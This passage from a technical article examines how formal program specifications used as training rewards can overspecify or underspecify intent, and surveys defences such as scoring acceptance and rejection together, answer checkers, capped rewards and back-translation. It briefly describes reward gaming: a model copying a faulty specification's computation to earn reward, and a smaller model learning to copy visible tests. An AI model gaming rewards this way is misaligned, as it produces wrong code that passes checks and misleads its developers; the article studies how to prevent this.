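All of these rates describe models before any training for strength, so they are at most a baseline. To measure the effect of the reward, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks before and after training, and include correct outputs that the given program doesn't produce. A higher rejection rate alone wouldn't show that the reward caused overspecification, because useful conditions can raise the rate as well as unrequested ones.

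The size of any effect would also depend on the tasks. A postcondition that a correct program satisfies can reject other correct outputs for valid inputs only if the problem has several right answers, as 92 of the 581 problems in *Verus-SpecGym* do. Scores for those 92 alone would be more informative than an average over all the problems.

### When the specification grades code

An overspecified specification becomes more costly when it is used to reward a model for writing code, because correct programs then lose reward. Suppose a model writes eight programs for Ann, who wants the position of a largest element. Three scan the array with `>` and return the first such position. Three use `>=` and return the last. One always returns 0 and one always returns the array's length, so both are wrong. A program earns 1 if it verifies and 0 if it doesn't, and every program that satisfies the specification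 comes with a working proof. These are the advantages under each specification:

| Specification | Scan with `>` | Scan with `>=` | Always returns 0 | Always returns the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Maximum | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| First-position | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

Training with the first-position specification discourages the correct scan with `>=` exactly as much as the two wrong programs. The weak range specification is more dangerous for Ann because training with it encourages a program that always returns 0, while any program that satisfies the first-position specification is correct for her. The main harm of overspecification in this example is wasted training signal.

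Rejecting correct programs does the most harm on difficult tasks. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one correct program 57% of the time. The chance that at least one program in the group earns the reward falls to 34% if the specification accepts half of the correct programs, and to 15% if it accepts one in five. The model learns nothing from the other groups. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time would be barely affected, since more than 99% of groups would still contain a rewarded program even if half of the correct ones were rejected.

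An overspecified specification rejects the same kinds of correct program every time, so it also changes which ones the model learns to write.

Overspecification can favour a worse algorithm. The collection that contains `LinearSearch` also has a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part left to search. On [1,4,4,6], it returns position 2 for the value 4, which is correct because any position holding the value is acceptable. If the specification also required the first position, this program would fail, while a slower scan from the left would pass.

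The amount of training signal lost depends on whether the model can read the specification. If it can, it may learn to return the first position and earn the reward for a program that Ann would also accept. If it sees only her request, it cannot determine which of two correct answers the specification requires.

Reading the specification doesn't help if no program can satisfy it, as may be the case for 1028C without its guarantee. Reading Gemini's specification for 2074D could do harm. A program that counted the points correctly would fail, while one that copied the specification's faulty computation could verify and earn the full reward, which would teach the model to write wrong code.

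Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that models can write correct code for problems they specify badly. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty specifications for 245 problems. The researchers could test its Python programs for 187 of these, and 153 were correct. Some of the 153 would have failed if graded against the model's own specification, but we can't tell from these figures how many, because a specification that was merely too weak would have accepted a correct program.

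Ordinary tests can reject correct programs for the same reason, even without a formal specification. A test for problem 1027C that compared a program's output with the printed answer would accept only one of the 36 correct outputs for the sample input. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by testing code only on problems where each input has a single correct output.

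## Checks and reward designs that limit overspecification

### Scoring acceptance and rejection together

A strength reward counts the outputs that a specification rejects. The most direct defence against overspecification is to also count the outputs that the specification accepts, for example by multiplying the acceptance rate by the rejection rate.

In the running example on [5,2,5], the correct outputs are 0 and 2, and 1 and 7 serve as the incorrect ones. The range postcondition accepts both correct outputs but rejects only 7, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first-position postcondition rejects both incorrect outputs but accepts only 0, so it also scores 0.5. The faithful maximum postcondition scores 1. Multiplying the acceptance and rejection rates gives 0 to both `ensures true`, which accepts everything, and `ensures false`, which rejects everything, whereas averaging the rates would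 give each 0.5.

These scores assume that somebody has listed both correct outputs. Designers who run only the left-to-right scan will miss 2, and they may even use it as a negative test:

| Postcondition | 0 and 2 listed as correct | 2 missing from the list | 2 used as a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| First-position | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

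If 2 is only missing from the tests, the faithful and overspecified postconditions tie, except that the faithful one has a slight advantage because it is easier to prove. If 2 is also a negative test, the overspecified postcondition scores higher, as it does under SpecRL. Under a verification gate, adding an acceptance rate computed from the given program's own outputs does not affect this comparison.

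Designers can also weight the two rates unequally, for instance by squaring one of them, which matters when a training group contains no faithful candidate. Suppose half the candidates have the range postcondition and half the first-position postcondition, and the list of correct outputs is complete. With equal weights, every candidate scores 0.5 and the group provides no training signal. Squaring the acceptance rate lowers the first-position score to 0.25 and pushes the model towards weak specifications, while squaring the rejection rate pushes it towards overspecified ones.

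Weights can partly compensate for labelling errors if the designers know which list contains more of them. Suppose 10% of the negative tests are really correct answers. A faithful specification then scores 0.90, while an overspecified one that rejects every negative test and 5% of the listed correct outputs scores 0.95. Cubing the acceptance rate lowers the overspecified score to about 0.86, below the faithful specification's 0.90. But if the errors are in the list of correct outputs, the same weighting favours weak specifications, because they accept the wrong answers on that list.

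*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses an all-or-nothing filter. A specification passes only if a model can prove that it accepts every correct output and can't prove that it accepts any incorrect one. The model first predicts whether the specification accepts an incorrect output, and attempts a proof only if the prediction is yes. If the model wrongly predicts no, a weak specification can pass the filter.

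In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) used Dafny for similar checks while building a set of 2,751 verified programs. Repairing specifications after compiler errors had gradually weakened the postconditions, so the researchers tested for weakness in two ways. They used Dafny to try to prove that no output except the expected one satisfies the postcondition, and they tested whether the postcondition accepts particular altered outputs. A separate check catches specifications that reject the expected output. The maximum postcondition fails the uniqueness proof on [5,2,5], as it does under the equivalence score.

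*Spec-Harness* reports acceptance and rejection rates separately for the precondition and the postcondition, which helps an agent repair a specification. In the paper's letter-swapping example, the precondition excluded valid characters and the postcondition left most results open, so the precondition had to be loosened and the postcondition tightened. An older score, the share of altered programs that fail verification, was 0.36 for this specification and rose only to 0.39 when the precondition was fixed. With the separate rates as feedback, Codex, Claude Code and a purpose-built agent all wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, measured on tests they hadn't seen.

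Running more tests is practical. Huang and colleagues spent about $250 on model calls to build 58,256 negative tests. During training, running such tests took 28% of the scoring time for Dafny, while verification took 53.5%. An equally long list of correct outputs should take about as long to check, so the main difficulty is finding those outputs.

### Finding other right answers

The simplest source of outputs for the list is a second correct program that works differently. For Ann's request, it could be a scan that uses `>=` or one that starts from the right. The designers run this program on the test inputs and add its outputs to the list. It doesn't need a proof because they use only its outputs.

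The inputs must include cases where the programs can differ. If ten numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, the maximum is tied only about 0.5% of the time. Drawing them from 1 to 3 raises this to about 91%.

To estimate how many programs are enough, suppose a specification excludes a share q of the correct programs and the designers draw n programs independently. Assuming the inputs reveal every difference, the chance that at least one program exposes the restriction is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance they need

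$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Share of correct programs excluded | Programs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Here q refers to the programs the designers actually draw. If a model breaks ties towards the front in 95% of its solutions, the designers will need about 59 samples to be reasonably sure of seeing another choice. Asking the model for a program that scans from the right would reveal the restriction at once, but only someone who already suspected it would think to ask. Contest programs by many people, like those behind *Verus-SpecGym*, probably vary more than samples from one model.

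*SpecGuardBench* uses deliberately faulty programs as alternatives. It splits a task into separate requirements and has a model write a program that violates exactly one of them. Checks for the other requirements should still accept this program. A second model confirms by majority vote that the program violates nothing else, and two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 tasks. This method doesn't need several complete solutions to produce alternatives. But the programs differ only where the model violated a neighbouring requirement, so they may all break ties in the same way.

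For tasks with very many right answers, an answer checker is more practical than a list of those answers. It takes an input and an output and tests whether the output is acceptable. A checker for Ann's request would accept 0 and 2 on [5,2,5] and reject 1 and 7, so it could label both correct and incorrect outputs.

*CodeContests+* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid outputs. Its agent looks for wording such as "output any of them" and writes a checker if it decides that a problem has more than one valid output. Otherwise, it picks a standard comparison, such as one that allows small differences between decimal numbers. If the agent misses that a problem has several valid outputs, that comparison may reject correct ones.

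Checkers generated by language models also need to be checked. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), language models write each checker, then review it and correct it when necessary. On a sample of 700 problems, most corrections made the validity checks stricter or the error tolerances more reasonable. *CodeHacker* (2026) also refined the checkers of *CodeContests+* because weak ones gave false verdicts. A stricter checker catches more wrong outputs, but if it is too strict, it will train a model to overspecify. For Ann's request, an accurate checker is in effect the maximum postcondition written as code, so a model can misread the request when writing the checker, just as it can when writing the specification. Checkers written by the people who set the problem are therefore safer.

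One correct output can expose a specification that no correct program can satisfy. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) checks specifications against examples while a model is still writing them. One task asks where to place a bomb on a grid, with positions counted from 1. For a grid with a single cell, the correct position is (1,1), but a draft specification that counts from 0 allows only (0,0). The solver treats any unfinished helper condition as unknown and finds that no definition of it could make the draft accept (1,1). The model can then fix the error before it writes the rest. A single example would reveal an unrequested tie-breaking rule only if the example violated that rule.

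### Restricting what a specification can express

Another approach is to make unwanted details impossible to write. Zeng and colleagues told the model that wrote specifications for their benchmark to use first-order logic, without recursive or dynamic-programming definitions. This keeps the `Largest` function out of a postcondition, so the specification doesn't reveal the algorithm. It doesn't rule out the first-position postcondition, which uses only ordinary quantifiers. The ban also makes it harder to specify tasks whose natural definition is recursive.

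Park, D'Antoni and Reps (2023), in *Synthesizing Specifications*, use a more selective restriction. Their tool, Spyro, receives a program and a small language defined by the user, and finds the strongest properties of the program that the language can express. With P for the program's behaviours, a property S in the language L is one of these if

$$P \subseteq S \quad\text{and no } S' \in L \text{ satisfies}\quad P \subseteq S' \subsetneq S$$

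Spyro combines such properties until no further property in L would make the specification stronger. If L could express the program's behaviour exactly, the result would again be S = P. Park and colleagues regard the limited language as an advantage because it produces short, readable properties.

Restricting the specification language can also prevent overspecification. Suppose the language for the running example can say that `p` is within the array, and can compare `a[p]` with all the elements using `<`, `<=`, `==`, `!=`, `>=` or `>`. The strongest specification of the scan in this language is the maximum postcondition. The first-position condition can't be expressed, since it needs to compare one position with another, which the language doesn't allow. The maximum postcondition is right for Ann but too weak for Ben. Someone still has to choose the language, because that choice supplies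 the information about intent that the program lacks.

A language can easily be too restrictive. In an example about reversing lists, the language can express only emptiness, equality and length. Spyro finds that reversing a list preserves its length and that reversing it twice restores the original. But a program that returned every list unchanged would satisfy all the properties Spyro found.

A poorly chosen specification language can also produce something close to copied tests. Park and colleagues give the example of a language that can only describe what happens when specific lists are reversed twice. The strongest specification in that language is an infinite collection of separate cases.

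Spyro's search separates negative examples that a property must reject from those it may reject, and moves a "may reject" example to the "must reject" group only after finding a valid property that rejects it. A training reward could similarly ignore outputs that nobody has confirmed as wrong. Spyro would still strengthen a specification wherever the specification language allowed it.

Spyro needs a suitable language and a solver that can handle the program, and some of its proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed size. These limits make it easier to use for a family of similar tasks than for a varied training set.

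### Capping the strength reward

A reward can also stop rising once a specification is strong enough. The subset reward in Re:Form works this way, since it gives nothing extra for exceeding the reference. Huang and colleagues compared a reward of this type with SpecRL's graded one. Besides the tests described earlier, they tried the 7-billion-parameter models on 107 longer programs from DafnyBench:

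| Training | Verifies | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.43% | 13.75% |
| Reward capped at the reference | 24.77% | 14.67% |
| SpecRL | 26.40% | 16.54% |

The capped reward produced a rejection rate 1.9 points lower than SpecRL's on these programs, and 6.7 points lower on the harder collection. Some of that difference may be overspecification that the cap prevented, but the experiments didn't test other correct programs. The two rewards also differ in that one is pass-or-fail and uses proofs, while the other is graded and uses tests. The figures therefore give only a rough idea of how much a cap lowers the rejection rate.

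A graded reward could also be capped. Suppose the negative tests for [5,2,5] are 1, 2 and 7, and a specification gets full marks for rejecting at least two of them. The maximum and first-position postconditions now tie, so the mislabelled 2 no longer favours the overspecified one. However, the first-position postcondition without its maximum clause also gets full marks, because it rejects 2 and 7. It therefore gets full marks despite rejecting a right answer, 2, and accepting a wrong one, 1.

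A cap on the number of rejected outputs can't distinguish between these cases. Designers also have to guess how many labels are wrong, and a low cap leaves real gaps unfixed. In the `findItem` example, a cap at five of the eight tests would have stopped the model from learning to find matches beyond the first position. Removing doubtful negative tests is better where possible, because a faithful specification can then earn full marks without a cap.

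### Searching for counterexamples

Property-based testing generates many random cases and looks for one that violates a stated property. LeetProof, the system described in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, applies it to Lean specifications before a model writes any code. The model drafts a specification with about ten test cases. For each case, Lean's testing library looks for counterexamples to three claims:

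- The input satisfies the precondition.
- The intended output satisfies the postcondition.
- No other output satisfies the postcondition.

The library tests the last claim by trying random outputs and small changes to the intended output, such as flipping true to false or deleting a list element. If the library finds a counterexample, the model revises its draft.

Testing is much faster than trying to prove the same claims. It found 13 defective reference specifications in VERINA in 9 minutes, while using an AI prover to compare specifications took about 8 hours. Together, the two methods found 34 problems in VERINA and CLEVER, of which 28 were postconditions that allowed too much.

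Testing is less effective against overspecification. When the researchers compared 188 of LeetProof's own specifications with *VERINA*'s references, they judged that five departed from the intent, all by being too strict. Two added a tie-breaking rule that the problem didn't ask for, and three imposed a false restriction in unusual cases. Testing couldn't detect those restrictions because none of the test cases violated them.

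The uniqueness check may encourage unrequested tie-breaking. For Ann's request on [5,2,5], it would report 2 as a counterexample to the faithful postcondition, and adding the first-position condition would remove the error. The paper attributes the two tie-breaking cases to a preference for deterministic specifications, which this check rewards.

With an answer checker, the same random search could detect both weakness and overspecification. An output that the checker rejects but the specification accepts would indicate weakness, while a rejection by the specification of an output that the checker accepts would indicate overspecification.

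Tests that should fail, like the one that exposed the faulty `LinearSearch` postcondition in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), can also help a model repair a specification. When Dafny proved such a test, the model received the error and tried again. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four faulty specifications in the study this way. These tests are precise and need no second program, but whoever writes them has to know which choices the request leaves open.

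### Translating the specification back into English

A model that has just read a request may see in the specification what it expects to see. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the comparison between two models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the request. The other compares that translation with the request, without seeing the specification, and confirms or disputes the match.

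An accurate translation of the first-position postcondition would be "the method returns the position of the *first* largest element." The judge can compare this with Ann's request for *a* largest element. This check needs only the request and two model calls, so it could work even without a second program.

Amster and colleagues tested it on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Some of the faithful statements were rewritten without changing their meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. The scores below average the share of faithful statements that the judge confirmed and the share of faulty ones that it disputed:

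| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| *claimcheck* | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

The judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when the translator could see the request. But a stronger judge may not need the separate translation. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single call that included the list scored 95.6% on Dafny, compared with 95.3% for a two-step version in which the judge also saw the specification.

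On Dafny, the main version disputed 94.5% of faulty specifications and confirmed 91.7% of faithful ones. If 100 of 1,000 specifications were faulty, it would dispute about 95 of those and about 75 of the 900 faithful ones, so roughly 44% of the disputed specifications would be false alarms. That rate is acceptable for deciding what a person should review, but it would make the reward noisy.

The judge's accuracy on overspecification could be lower than its overall scores. The Dafny examples come from 62 short textbook programs in CloverBench. The scores don't separate specifications that are too strong from those that are too weak or wrong, so they don't show how often the judge notices when a specification allows only one of several right answers and the user didn't ask for that restriction. The Lean, Isabelle and Rocq examples are mathematical theorems, and many of the faulty ones state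 the opposite of the original.

### Testing specifications with labelled programs

*SWE-Proof*, which provides verified versions of 500 real software fixes, puts each specification through several checks. In one, language models look for inputs on which the specification and the repaired code disagree. This catches false restrictions, but it compares the specification with only one program. In another, models test whether the specification is too weak by trying to write an incorrect program that satisfies it.

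Another gate, property-based falsification, can expose overspecification more directly. Models write a set of correct and incorrect programs, label each with the verdict it should receive, and the verifier checks them against the fixed specification. For Ann, a scan that uses `>=` and is labeled "correct" would expose the first-position condition. However, each correct program needs its own proof, so a failure may mean only that the proof is incomplete. The gate also depends on someone thinking of the right alternative, though the set of programs can be reused whenever the specification changes.

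The leakage gate checks for specifications that copy the algorithm. A script looks for names, file paths and descriptions taken from the fix, and then a model tries to reconstruct the fix from the specification alone. If the model succeeds, the specification reveals too much. The first-position postcondition would probably pass, since it reveals little about the code beyond how the scan breaks ties.

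In a related audit, the researchers examined specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from a description of the problem and the existing code, without seeing the fix. Averaged over three verifiers, 13.1% of the specifications were overspecified, meaning they rejected intended behaviour in the functions they covered, and 3.9% were too weak in those functions, meaning they allowed a faulty program. The most common problem was omission, with 42.5% leaving out part of what the task required. Language models made these judgements, so the figures may include their mistakes.

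### Writing and freezing the specification first

If a model writes the specification before the code, the specification can't copy details from that code. Freezing the specification then prevents the model from changing it to make a proof easier. Bakšys and colleagues call this "problem freezing". Wang and colleagues use a similar method to build the AuXSpec dataset. They generate the specification, its executable form and the program in separate stages, and later repairs can't change parts that have already passed.

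The rule has to prevent the model from strengthening the specification as well as weakening it. Bakšys and colleagues found that models struggled to write only the implementation when a specification contained several helper functions. They therefore let the model rewrite the specification, provided that it kept every precondition unchanged and included all the original postconditions. The model could also add new postconditions, so it could start with the maximum postcondition, write the left-to-right scan and then add the first-position condition.

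Such additions can help prove facts about one implementation. Storing them separately from the frozen specification would keep that benefit without requiring other programs to satisfy them.

Freezing the specification is easy to enforce, but it also preserves misreadings of the request, so the other checks need to come first. In SpecRL and Re:Form, the program comes before the specification by design, so freezing can't keep the program's details out of the specification unless the designers change the task.

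### What has been tested in reinforcement learning

Researchers have used only some of these defences to reward a model for writing specifications:

| Defence | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect outputs | Reinforcement learning in AuXSpec; filters in other work |
| Cap at a reference specification | Reinforcement learning in Re:Form and the comparison with SpecRL |
| Outputs from several independent programs | Evaluation in *Verus-SpecGym* |
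| Generated answer checkers | Grading code, including in reinforcement learning |
| Restricted languages | Benchmark construction and specification search |
| Property-based testing | Filter before code generation; audits of benchmarks |
| Two-step back-translation | Evaluation in *claimcheck* |
| Labelled programs and leakage gate | Benchmark construction in *SWE-Proof* |
| Freezing the specification | Construction of training data |

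AuXSpec provides the best evidence that a reward can include both kinds of test. After reinforcement learning, the larger model's single-attempt success rate on the AuXSpec test problems rose from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 33 of the 300 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that it never solved. Wang and colleagues also used judges; without them, the smaller model learned to copy the visible tests. But they took each correct output from one reference solution and mostly excluded problems with several right answers, so the gains don't show that the reward would protect Ann's choice of position.

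Results from filters may not carry over to training, because a filter leaves the model unchanged. Suppose 80% of a model's specifications are faithful, 19% have faults that a check catches and 1% have faults that it misses. After filtering, only about 1.2% of the remaining specifications are faulty. If the same check is used to assign rewards, specifications with missed faults are rewarded as much as faithful ones. If they also get extra reward for strength, training can raise their share above the original 1%.
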